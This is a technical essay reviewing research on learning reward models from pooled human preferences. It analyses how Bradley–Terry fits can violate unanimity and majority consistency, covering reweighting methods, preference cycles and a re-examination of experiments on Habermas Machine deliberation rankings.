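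As practical advice, Hollender and Kraiczy suggest dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss, which leaves every linear voter's preferences unchanged. This removes the violation in Proposition 1, but it can create violations on data where the ordinary fit had none. Suppose the responses are spread evenly over an ellipse twice as tall as it is wide, so the ordinary fit respects unanimity. Normalising the differences makes their lengths equal but leaves more of their directions close to vertical. If 60% of voters have weights at 45° and 40% have weights at 226°, the best weights become about $(0.34,0.39)$, and the fit reverses every unanimous preference.

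They also suggest looking for directional imbalance with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most and least. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes a method that applies PCA to the differences between preferred and rejected responses, but does so to split one reward into several components. As a test for unanimity, PCA would flag the harmless ellipse and can miss real gaps in the data. Suppose half of the comparisons differ only in feature 1 and half only in feature 2, with equal lengths. PCA then shows perfect balance. If the voters' weights are $(2,1)$ and $(3,1)$, both voters always choose the response with more of the feature that differs, so training from zero gives both features the same weight. Both voters prefer the first response when the features differ by $(1,-1.5)$, but the reward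 ranks it lower.

A better check would rescale the features until PCA shows equal variation in all directions, then test whether the rescaled differences have the same mix of lengths in every direction, with no gaps between the main axes.

### Reweighting comparisons

*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that in large reward models, a pair's effect on the final layer is its prediction error multiplied by the distance between its two feature vectors. The two responses in a pair that tests reasoning often differ by a single logical slip, so their vectors are close together and the pair has little influence on training. The paper proposes NormBT, which divides each pair's loss by that distance, relative to a running average.

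Xie and colleagues trained reward models from two language models on two datasets of 80,000 pairs each. Across the four combinations, NormBT raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of agreement with known preferences, by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points and reasoning accuracy by 3.3 to 7.6 points. Accuracy fell in some categories, with one model losing 2.2 points on chat and 1.1 on safety. Standardising each response's feature vector with LayerNorm left the average unchanged, because it does not even out the distances between paired responses.

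NormBT differs from the normalisation in Theorem 4. With the Bradley–Terry penalty $\ell$, the two losses for a pair are

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{\|z\|}\,\ell(-\theta\cdot z)}_{\text{NormBT}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\ell\!\left(-\theta\cdot\frac{z}{\|z\|}\right)}_{\text{Theorem 4}}.$$

NormBT makes each comparison's pull independent of its length, but the penalty on large gaps still grows with length. In the example where vertical comparisons are twice as long as horizontal ones, NormBT's weighting increases the reversal from 0.04 to 0.06. The gains on RewardBench are therefore not evidence that NormBT restores unanimity. Both methods also give more influence to pairs of nearly identical responses, where human judgements are least consistent.

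Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, reweight responses instead of directions. They prove that with free scores and an L2 penalty, adding a near-duplicate of one response can substantially change the fitted rewards. To address this, they weight each response by the share of the feature space closer to it than to any other response, then multiply each pair's loss by the weights of both responses.

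In an example by Procaccia and colleagues on a unit square, responses at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate at $(0.9,1)$ reduces the weight of $(1,1)$ to 0.025 and gives the new response 0.395, while the other two weights barely change. They also tested the method on descriptions of Paris, using a language model to simulate annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicates changed the topic that scored highest under the standard fit from romance to art, but hardly affected the weighted fit.

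They prove nothing about unanimity for linear rewards, but their weights make the data resemble responses spread evenly over the chosen space. If that space is a ball or an ellipse, the stretching argument applies in the limit of many responses. Their main experiment uses a cube, where that argument gives no guarantee. Evenly filling a space with hundreds of dimensions would also take far more responses than anyone could collect.

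### Choosing new comparisons

Reweighting cannot add information about a direction that is missing from the data. Generating responses costs much less than labelling them, so a developer could generate many and send annotators only the pairs that cover missing directions. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, develop such a method for direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. For a linear model, their criterion depends on the average of $zz^{\mathsf T}$ over the chosen pairs, a matrix that measures how much information the data contain about each direction. Their theory requires some information about every direction that affects the model's choices.

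The paper proves upper and lower bounds on the chatbot's expected shortfall, both of which shrink in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ labels. In one experiment, the researchers chose pairs from a pool of 160,800 human comparisons. When they chose 50% or 60% of the pool, GPT-4.1 judged the resulting chatbots better than ones trained on an arbitrary selection of the same size.

These bounds assume that one true Bradley–Terry reward generates all the labels, so disagreement is only noise. They therefore don't cover unanimity among voters with different values. Selecting comparisons efficiently may also work against uniform coverage. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours pairs with nearly equal rewards, because their labels are the hardest to predict. For a linear reward and feature differences of similar length, these are the pairs whose differences are nearly at right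 angles to the current weights.

### From uniform data to finite samples

Theorem 4 applies to infinitely many comparisons, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave explicit sample sizes to future work. Sampling error is a serious problem when there are more features than voters. For example, with two principles as voters and 2,048 features, unanimity allows only weights in a flat, two-dimensional wedge. Weights fitted to finitely many randomly drawn comparisons will almost always lie slightly outside that wedge, which violates unanimity in some direction.

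A finite-sample guarantee would therefore have to ignore pairs that some voter only barely prefers. If the fitted weights are $\sum_i\lambda_i v_i+e$, with $\lambda_i\ge0$ and an error $e$, then a direction that every voter prefers by at least $\tau$ gets a reward of at least

$$\tau\sum_i\lambda_i-\|e\|.$$

The fit respects all such preferences once the error is smaller than $\tau\sum_i\lambda_i$. It is an open question how many comparisons this takes, but the number will depend on how strongly the voters disagree, because opposing voters shrink the weights.

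Sampling error also complicates the balance check. If a developer drew 8,000 directions uniformly at random in 2,048 dimensions, random matrix theory predicts that PCA would show about nine times as much variation along the strongest component as along the weakest.

Hollender and Kraiczy also ask whether an embedding space has any natural standard of evenness. A uniform spread of directions includes many differences that would never occur between two plausible answers, and a developer who reweights towards it loses accuracy on common comparisons to protect rare ones. The theorem also assumes fixed features, but in most reward models training changes the features, which changes the direction and length of every comparison.

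## Learned representations and preference cycles

Dong, Yu and Poupart let the feature map vary in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. They separate the prediction loss due to distinctions that the features miss from the loss due to preferences that no set of scores could reproduce. They claim that richer features reduce the first loss but expose more of the preferences that scores cannot fit.

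### Splitting the excess loss

Let $\bar p(a,b)$ be the pooled probability that $a$ beats $b$, averaged over all annotators. No model can do better than to predict $\bar p$ for every pair. If the pooled probability is $p$ and the model predicts $q$, its excess loss per label is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=p\ln\frac pq+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which is zero only when $q=p$.

Responses with identical features must receive the same score, so a feature map sorts responses into groups. Dong and colleagues place no other restriction on the reward, which makes it a table with one free score per group. Let $\tilde p(a,b)$ be the average of $\bar p$ over all pairs with one response from $a$'s group and one from $b$'s. The excess loss is then exactly

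$$\underbrace{\mathbb E\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p)}_{\text{representation term}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\tilde p\,\|\,\sigma(r_a-r_b)\bigr)}_{\text{agreement term}}.$$

The representation term measures the loss from merging responses that people treat differently. The agreement term measures the loss from fitting the group averages with scores. The split is exact because the reward gap is the same for every pair drawn from the same two groups, so only the average $\tilde p$ affects how well that gap fits.

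### Three responses in a cycle

In their three-response example, $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$, each with probability 2/3. The three voters in the earlier Condorcet cycle produce these probabilities.

To match a probability of 2/3, a reward gap has to be $\ln 2$. Three such gaps around the cycle add up to $3\ln 2\approx 2.08$, but for any scores

$$(r_a-r_b)+(r_b-r_c)+(r_c-r_a)=0.$$

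Therefore, no scores can reproduce all three probabilities. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), a paper on annotators with limited attention, states that, in general, an exact Bradley–Terry reward exists if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle.

A feature map that separates all three responses has a representation term of zero. By symmetry the best scores tie, so the model predicts 1/2 for every pair, and the agreement term is $\mathrm{KL}(2/3\,\|\,1/2)\approx 0.057$ per pair. If a coarser map merges $b$ and $c$, their results against $a$ are averaged. Response $a$ beats $b$ two thirds of the time and $c$ one third of the time, which averages to one half. Tied scores fit that average perfectly, so the agreement term is zero despite the cycle, but the representation term rises to 0.057 and the total loss stays the same.

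A cycle sum can be nonzero even without a majority cycle. In the variant by Siththaranjan and colleagues, $a$ beats both $b$ and $c$ 60% of the time, and $b$ beats $c$ 90% of the time. The majority order is $a, b, c$, but the log-odds from $a$ to $b$ to $c$ and back to $a$ sum to $\ln 9\approx 2.20$.

### A lower bound on the loss

Dong and colleagues turn the cycle sum into a lower bound. Let $C$ be the sum of the log-odds of $\tilde p$ around three randomly drawn responses. Since reward gaps around a cycle cancel, the model's errors on the three log-odds must add up to $C$, and their squares must add up to at least $C^2/3$. Averaging over triples gives

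$$\text{agreement term}\;\ge\;\tfrac1{18}\,\mathbb E\bigl[\kappa\,C^2\bigr].$$

The factor $\kappa$ reflects how quickly the loss grows with an error in the log-odds. The theorem covers only rewards whose predicted probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, which keeps $\kappa$ above zero.

The bound is loose in the three-response example. Dong and colleagues draw both responses in a pair independently, so a third of the pairs match a response with itself and contribute zero to the average agreement term. This lowers the average to 0.038, which is still well above the bound of at most 0.012.

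For $d$ features, they combine this with a bound on the representation term:

$$\text{excess loss}\;\ge\;2e_d+\tfrac12\,\ell_\delta^2\,P_d.$$

Here $e_d$ is the average squared difference between $\bar p$ and $\tilde p$, and $\ell_\delta$ is the log-odds of probability $\tfrac12+\delta$. $P_d$ is the $\kappa$-weighted share of triples in which the group averages form a majority cycle with every margin at least $\delta$.

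Dong and colleagues also assume that the feature maps are nested, so a richer map keeps every distinction that a poorer one makes. Under this assumption, $e_d$ never rises as features are added. $P_d$ can rise or fall, and they prove only that a lower bound on it never falls.

Richer features can even reduce the agreement term. Suppose that four responses follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with strengths of 4 for $a$ and $c$ and 1 for $b$ and $d$. Giving each response its own score fits these preferences perfectly. If the feature map merges $c$ with $d$, $a$ beats $b$ 80% of the time, while the merged group beats $b$ 65% of the time and loses to $a$ 65% of the time. Merging therefore raises the cycle sum from 0 to about 0.15, an inconsistency that was not in the original preferences.

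The paper's extension to direct preference optimisation replaces $2e_d$ with $8e_d$, which is incorrect. When the coarse map merges $b$ and $c$ in the three-response example, $8e_d$ is about 0.148, but a chatbot that training has left unchanged has an excess loss of 0.038. A factor of 2 would be correct for direct preference optimisation too.

### How common cycles are

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), by Liu and colleagues and cited by Xiao and colleagues, shows that if at least three annotators draw their rankings uniformly at random, the probability of a cycle among $n$ responses is at least $1-c_1e^{-c_2n}$ for positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. With three responses, the probability approaches about 8.8% as the number of annotators grows.

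The agreement term depends on the share of triples that are inconsistent, not on whether any cycle exists. If three annotators rank responses uniformly at random, the chance that a given triple forms a majority cycle is 12 in 216, or 5.6%, however many responses there are. A long list of responses will almost certainly contain a cycle, but most of its triples will not be cyclic. Cycles are rarer in practice because real annotators agree more than random ones would.

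### Whether richer features can raise the loss

Dong and colleagues describe a sweet spot where the two terms balance. With nested maps, however, the lowest achievable loss never rises as features are added, because any reward based on the coarser features is also a function of the richer ones. An increase in the agreement term can therefore at most cancel the fall in the representation term, as it does in the three-response example.

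The lower bound doesn't contradict this, because a lower bound can rise while the loss above it falls. If we replace $P_d$ with the quantity that Dong and colleagues prove never falls, the coefficient of $e_d$ becomes

$$2-\frac{3\,\ell_\delta^2}{2\,\delta^2}.$$

Since $\ell_\delta$ is at least $4\delta$, this coefficient is at most −22. The resulting bound therefore only rises as the features improve and $e_d$ shrinks, so it has no minimum at an intermediate number of features.

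Their theory shows that better features cannot remove all of the excess loss. Once the features distinguish every response, the remaining loss comes from disagreement that a single score cannot express. Extra features can also hurt predictions on new comparisons by overfitting a small dataset, even when the pooled preferences contain no cycles.

### Training features and rewards together

Dong and colleagues argue that training the features and the final layer together does not give the best balance either. They analyse a loop in which each round fits a reward to the current mix of responses, then multiplies every response's probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales. With the feature map fixed, $e_d$ rises in a round if the pairs whose differences the features miss also tend to have high rewards, and nothing in the loop prevents this. The share of triples that form cycles changes similarly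 and can also rise or fall.

They also show that the loop can stop only when all the responses still in use have the same reward, which they call degenerate. This can be a good outcome. In the earlier example where seven of ten annotators prefer $a$ to $b$, the reward gap is $\ln(7/3)$, so with $\beta=1$ each round multiplies the odds of $a$ by 7/3. After ten rounds $a$ is about 4,800 times as likely as $b$. The loop has settled on the preferred response, so there is nothing left to rank. In the three-response cycle, by contrast, the response that beats the most common one becomes more likely until another response overtakes it.

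These results apply only when the mix of responses changes from round to round, with no pull back towards the original chatbot. They do not cover ordinary reward-model training, where the comparisons stay fixed while the language model and its head change together. They also compare $e_d$ before and after a reweighting under the same feature map, so they do not show how much retraining the map would recover.

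### Experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbots

The synthetic experiments use several types of annotator, whose utilities combine a shared ranking, a cyclic component that differs between types, and noise. Each item has a random binary code, and the feature map keeps the first $d$ digits, so the maps for different $d$ are nested. Dong and colleagues fit one score for each group of items that share these $d$ digits.

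They also use three real datasets: joke ratings from Jester, rankings of sushi types, and human judgements of chatbot dialogues from MT-Bench. The features come from two pretrained text encoders, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and all-mpnet-base-v2, whose full outputs have 384 and 768 dimensions. They test both encoders on Jester and Sushi but only MiniLM on MT-Bench.

As the dimension grew, the representation term fell and the agreement term rose. The total loss was often lowest at an intermediate dimension on the synthetic, Jester and Sushi data, but Dong and colleagues say only that this may be true on MT-Bench. They found similar patterns for rewards extracted from direct preference optimisation. In a separate synthetic test of the training loop, the total loss rose over ten rounds.

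The intermediate minimum on synthetic data needs another explanation, because those maps are nested and the best achievable loss cannot rise. Gradient descent may have stopped before it reached the best scores, which takes longer with more groups, or the fit may have given every pair of groups the same weight even though some groups contain many more items. For direct preference optimisation, the evaluation averages the rewards of one fixed chatbot within each group, so it does not optimise the scores at each dimension. Fitting the scores to convergence with the correct weights would show whether the minimum remains.

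### Prediction loss and axiom violations

All these experiments measure how well the model predicts pooled probabilities. They do not count how many unanimous or majority preferences the fitted scores reverse, and the agreement term is a poor predictor of either kind of reversal.

Of the two examples with three responses, only the one with the lower agreement term violates majority consistency. The cycle has an agreement term of 0.057 per pair, but majority consistency requires nothing for a cycle. In the variant by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the agreement term is about 0.048, and the fit puts $b$ above $a$, against the majority.

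The unanimity example again uses the three voters who rank four responses $a, b, d, c$; $d, c, a, b$; and $c, a, b, d$. All three place $b$ immediately below $a$. If the features merge $a$ with $b$, the merged group, $d$, and $c$ form the cycle of 2/3 majorities. The table gives the loss averaged over the six pairs when every voter judges all of them.

| Feature map | Representation term | Agreement term | Total | Lead of a over b |
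|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b merged | 0.116 | 0.043 | 0.158 | 0 |
| All four separate | 0 | 0.115 | 0.115 | 1.06 |

The merged map violates unanimity because it gives responses $a$ and $b$ the same score. Separating them satisfies unanimity but nearly triples the agreement term.

A coarse map can also reverse a unanimous preference while the agreement term is zero. Suppose every voter ranks four responses, from best to worst, as $w, a, b, z$, and the features merge $a$ with $z$ and $b$ with $w$. The group with $b$ wins three of the four comparisons between groups, so the fit places $b$ above $a$ by $\ln 3$ and matches the group average exactly. If each response had its own score, $a$ would rank above $b$.

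Free scores respect unanimity even when majorities form cycles, and this still holds under the sampling that Dong and colleagues assume. If the two responses in each pair are drawn independently, a common response appears in more comparisons, but every other response faces it in the same share of its own comparisons, so the earlier proof still applies. In their setting, then, a map that separates all responses never reverses a unanimous preference.

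Richer features can make a linear reward violate unanimity, as they did in the five-response profile. The majority preferences in that profile contain no cycle, so the violation comes from the limits of the reward class, as in Hollender and Kraiczy's results for polynomials and networks.

A reward model can fit the pooled probabilities perfectly and still rank responses badly. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* considers annotators who fall back on a default, such as a liking for familiar formats, when they do not read closely. If the default adds a fixed bonus to each response, a Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce the pooled probabilities exactly. But it will rank a response above one that careful readers would value more whenever the first response's extra bonus exceeds the difference in value.

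Chatbots trained on preferences show a related gap between the training objective and how the model ranks responses. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that most leading preference-tuned models of the time gave the preferred response a higher likelihood in fewer than 60% of pairs on common datasets. It attributes this to direct preference optimisation, whose loss is poorly suited to correcting even mild ranking errors in the starting model. Annotators did not necessarily agree unanimously on those pairs, so the figure does not measure violations of unanimity.

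Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often a linear Bradley–Terry fit reversed unanimous pairs as the number of features grew. They used all-mpnet-base-v2, one of the encoders in the experiments on jokes and sushi, and reduced its output with PCA. On 100 questions with four statements each, the fit reversed 14.9% of unanimous pairs with 25 features, 11.1% with 50 and 7.9% with 75. The questions have 300 independent reward gaps in total, so each added feature brought the linear reward closer to being able to score each statement independently.

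## A measurement on five hundred deliberation questions

The counts for 25, 50 and 75 features come from the smaller runs of an experiment on real rankings. In the main run, Nasipuri and colleagues fitted one linear reward to 500 questions at a time, using all 768 encoder features. For each question, five people ranked the same four statements, so missing comparisons can hardly explain the reversals.

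### Where the rankings come from

The rankings come from tests of the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements for a group to agree on (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*). Groups of UK residents, typically five people, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each participant privately wrote a short opinion, and the system turned the opinions into several candidate statements of the group's view. Participants ranked the statements by how much they agreed with each, criticised the winner, and then ranked a revised set.

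Tessler and colleagues also trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on such rankings, but their model takes a participant's opinion as an input and predicts that person's ranking. The Schulze method, a voting rule, then combines the predicted rankings. The reward in Nasipuri and colleagues' experiment depends only on the question and the statement, so each statement gets one score even if the five people disagree about it.

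PrefLib, an online library of preference data, publishes 2,710 of these elections, each with five participants and four statements. The statements can be very similar. *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes a session in which the revised statements changed only minor details of the earlier winner.

Neither the main text of Tessler and colleagues' article nor PrefLib's description mentions tied statements, and Nasipuri and colleagues assume in their definitions that there are none. Ties would make little difference to unanimity anyway. If nobody ranks $b$ above $a$ and somebody ranks $a$ above $b$, then $a$ has at least as many wins and at most as many losses as $b$ against every third statement. The proof that swaps two scores therefore still works if the developer leaves out tied comparisons.

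### How the violations are counted

Hollender and Kraiczy require unanimity only on comparisons that every voter made. If all 2,500 rankings in a trial were pooled, this requirement would never apply, because only five people judged any given pair. Nasipuri and colleagues instead treat each question as its own election and count a pair as unanimous if all five people who judged it agree.

They count reversals among the other majority pairs separately. Where majorities form a cycle, they drop the same preferences as in their linear programs. The table gives the average share of pairs that each method's linear part reversed.

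| Method | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Minimum-slack program | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Penalised program | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

The last column is a weighted average of the other two, which implies that about 25% of the pairs are unanimous. Five people ranking at random would all agree on only 6% of pairs. Five hundred questions have 3,000 pairs, so if few were dropped, about 760 were unanimous. On that estimate, the Bradley–Terry fit reversed about 17 of the unanimous pairs and about 510 of the others, while the penalised program reversed roughly 3 and 38.

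The paper's introduction reports a "16.12% reduction" in violations. This is the percentage-point difference between 17.51% and 1.39%, and the relative reduction is 92%.

### What free scores would do

When scores are free, rankings are strict, and all six pairs of a question enter the loss, the total-wins theorem rules out any reversal of a unanimous pair. But Nasipuri and colleagues also leave the dropped pairs out of the Bradley–Terry loss, so the loss for a question with a majority cycle does not include all six.

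Unanimity still holds in that case. Let a statement's surplus be its actual wins minus its predicted wins. Suppose all five voters prefer $a$ to $b$ but $b$ scores at least as high. The direct comparison would then make $a$'s surplus at least 5 larger than $b$'s. Dropping pairs can reduce this difference by less than 2 for each of the other two statements, so it would still be more than 1. But both surpluses are zero at the best-fitting scores, so $b$ cannot score as high as $a$. The 2.24% therefore depends on the reward being linear.

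Free scores would still reverse some majorities, though only narrow ones when all six pairs are present. Each voter who prefers $a$ to $b$ gives $a$ between 1 and 3 more wins than $b$, depending on how many places apart they are. If four voters prefer $a$, they contribute a lead of at least 4 and the dissenter takes away at most 3, so a majority of four to one is never reversed. A majority of three to two can be reversed. For example, if three voters rank the statements $a, b, c, d$ and two rank them $b, c, d, a$, then $b$ has 12 wins and $a$ has 9.

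Nasipuri and colleagues do not report how much of the 22.71% would remain with free scores. As a rough comparison, if five voters ranked four statements at random, free scores would reverse 6.3% of the non-unanimous majority pairs and tie another 9.9%, before any pairs are dropped. The figures for real rankings could be higher or lower, and anyone could compute them from PrefLib's files.

### What a linear reward could do

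A trial has about 760 unanimous pairs and 768 features, so a linear reward could set the reward gap on each pair freely if the pairs' feature differences were linearly independent. Some pairs are redundant, since a group that unanimously prefers $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$ also prefers $a$ to $c$. In a typical trial, some linear reward should therefore satisfy every unanimous preference. If so, the restriction to linear rewards forces none of the 2.24% violation rate.

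The majority preferences are harder to satisfy all at once. Each question has three independent gaps, 1,500 in total. Cover's method for counting rankings of a single list extends to separate questions, and it implies that a linear reward could produce half of all combinations of rankings with about 958 features, but practically none with 768. If the majority preferences were unrelated to the features, a linear reward would almost certainly have to reverse some of them.

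However, the penalised program found weights that reverse only 1.39% of all pairs, and even better weights may exist. At least 16.12 of the 17.51 percentage points are therefore avoidable within the linear class. The Bradley–Terry penalty may not cause the whole difference, because the Bradley–Terry fit uses all five votes, whereas the programs treat each majority as a single label. Fitting the Bradley–Terry loss to the majority labels would separate the effect of the penalty from that of the labels.

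Narrow majorities are so vulnerable partly because their best-fitting reward gaps are small. The gap is $\ln 1.5\approx 0.41$ for a vote of three to two, compared with $\ln 4\approx 1.39$ for four to one. If sharing weights with the other questions shifts each gap by 0.5 in the wrong direction, only the three-to-two majority is reversed.

The lengths and directions of the feature differences may also matter, as in Hollender and Kraiczy's examples, but the experiment does not vary either. Dividing each difference by its length and refitting would partly test this.

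### Limited weights and unfinished training

Nasipuri and colleagues' fit has no L2 penalty, but it keeps every weight between −1 and 1. The linear programs have the same limit, which restricts them much less because they require a margin of only 0.00001. The Bradley–Terry loss favours gaps of around 1 on many disputed pairs and larger gaps on unanimous ones. If the limit prevents such gaps, it can cause reversals by itself, as in Hollender and Kraiczy's example with a single voter. Nasipuri and colleagues do not say how many weights reached the limit.

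The fit may also have stopped too early. They used a general-purpose optimiser (SLSQP) with a cap of 100 iterations and do not report whether it converged. On 100 questions, the fit took 23 seconds with 25 features, 46 with 50, 66 with 75 and 89 with 100, or about 0.9 seconds per feature. Times would grow like this if the optimiser estimated the slope for one weight at a time and every run took about the same number of iterations, perhaps because they all reached the cap. This evidence is only circumstantial, but running the fit for longer would be an easy way to check.

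The 17.51% comes from this training procedure. The exact Bradley–Terry optimum could reverse fewer pairs or more, and checking this would require refitting the data without the limit and to convergence.

Sampling error is a smaller concern. The overall rate for Bradley–Terry has a spread of only 0.56 points, although the paper does not state the number of trials on real data. The captions of the appendix tables describe the spreads as standard deviations across questions, which is almost certainly wrong. Each question has at most six pairs, so violation rates would vary far more from question to question. The spreads are probably standard deviations across trials. Two trials share about 92 of their 500 questions on average, so the trials are not fully independent.

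Nasipuri and colleagues describe no held-out pairs and appear to have counted violations on the same pairs they used for fitting. That is appropriate for testing whether a reward satisfies the axioms on a given profile, but it does not show that the linear programs would rank new statements better. With 768 weights for 1,500 gaps, a program that directly penalises shortfalls on these pairs can do well partly by fitting chance patterns in the sample.

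### Fewer features

The appendix repeats the experiment with PCA-reduced features. For 500 questions, the reversal rates were as follows.

| Features | Unanimous, Bradley–Terry | Unanimous, penalised program | All pairs, Bradley–Terry | All pairs, penalised program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8.34% | 9.26% | 25.71% | 23.48% |
| 200 | 6.70% | 8.44% | 24.40% | 22.12% |
| 250 | 6.29% | 8.04% | 23.91% | 20.60% |
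| 500 | 3.34% | 5.07% | 20.50% | 13.31% |
| 768 | 2.24% | 0.44% | 17.51% | 1.39% |

With 500 features or fewer, the Bradley–Terry fit reversed fewer unanimous pairs than the penalised program, even though it reversed more pairs overall. The difference in labels may explain this. When a reward gap is close to zero, a unanimous pair contributes five times as much to the Bradley–Terry gradient as a three-to-two pair with the same feature difference, because its net vote is 5 instead of 1. The penalised program gives both pairs equal weight. When the features cannot fit every pair, Bradley–Terry therefore reverses narrow majorities first.

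The penalised program improves from 13.31% to 1.39% between 500 and 768 features, partly because it has more weights. PCA may also have removed useful information, because it keeps the directions in which all 2,000 statements vary most. These may mostly separate topics, such as Brexit from childcare, rather than the four statements on the same topic.

The slack follows a similar pattern. With all weights at zero, each question with a complete majority ranking needs total corrections of four times the margin, or 0.02 for 500 questions. The minimum-slack program needed 0.0126 with 150 features, 0.0079 with 500 and 0.0021 with 768. The linear part of the reward thus reduced the corrections needed by about nine tenths with all 768 features, but by only about a third with 150.

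### Synthetic profiles

Nasipuri and colleagues also generated artificial voters whose disagreement they could control. They drew random features and weights, used these to produce a reference ranking, and sampled each voter's ranking from a Mallows model. In this model, a ranking is less likely the more pairs it reverses from the reference. A dispersion of 0 makes all voters agree with the reference, and a dispersion of 1 makes their rankings completely random.

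The main test has 11 voters, 50 responses and 25 features, with 20 random repetitions. In the paper's curves, the penalised program had the lowest violation rates across the range. The Bradley–Terry fit had much higher rates, and the gap widened as the voters disagreed more. The reference ranking is realizable, so a linear reward can satisfy every preference when the voters agree. As disagreement grows, the majorities gradually move away from what the features can express.

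The unanimity rates at high dispersion are calculated from very few pairs. With completely random rankings, all 11 voters agree on about one pair in a thousand, so a profile with 1,225 pairs has about 1.2 unanimous ones, and twenty repetitions would give about 24.

A smaller test has 3 voters, 6 responses and 5 features. Five features are enough to give six responses in general position any rewards, and, as expected, neither linear program had any violations. An exact, unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit would match free scores here and reverse no unanimous pair, though it could still reverse majorities. The test is therefore a useful check on the training procedure, because any reversed unanimous pair would have to come from the limit on the weights or from stopping early.

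Two runs in the appendix keep 3 voters and 5 features but raise the number of responses to 10 and 15. By Cover's count, a linear reward can produce only 3.5% of all rankings of 10 responses and about one in 240,000 rankings of 15.

Another run, with 3 voters, 25 responses and 10 features, varied the penalty $\lambda$ from 0 to 200 at a dispersion of 0.5. The total shortfall fell steadily as $\lambda$ rose, but the number of reversed pairs did not always fall.
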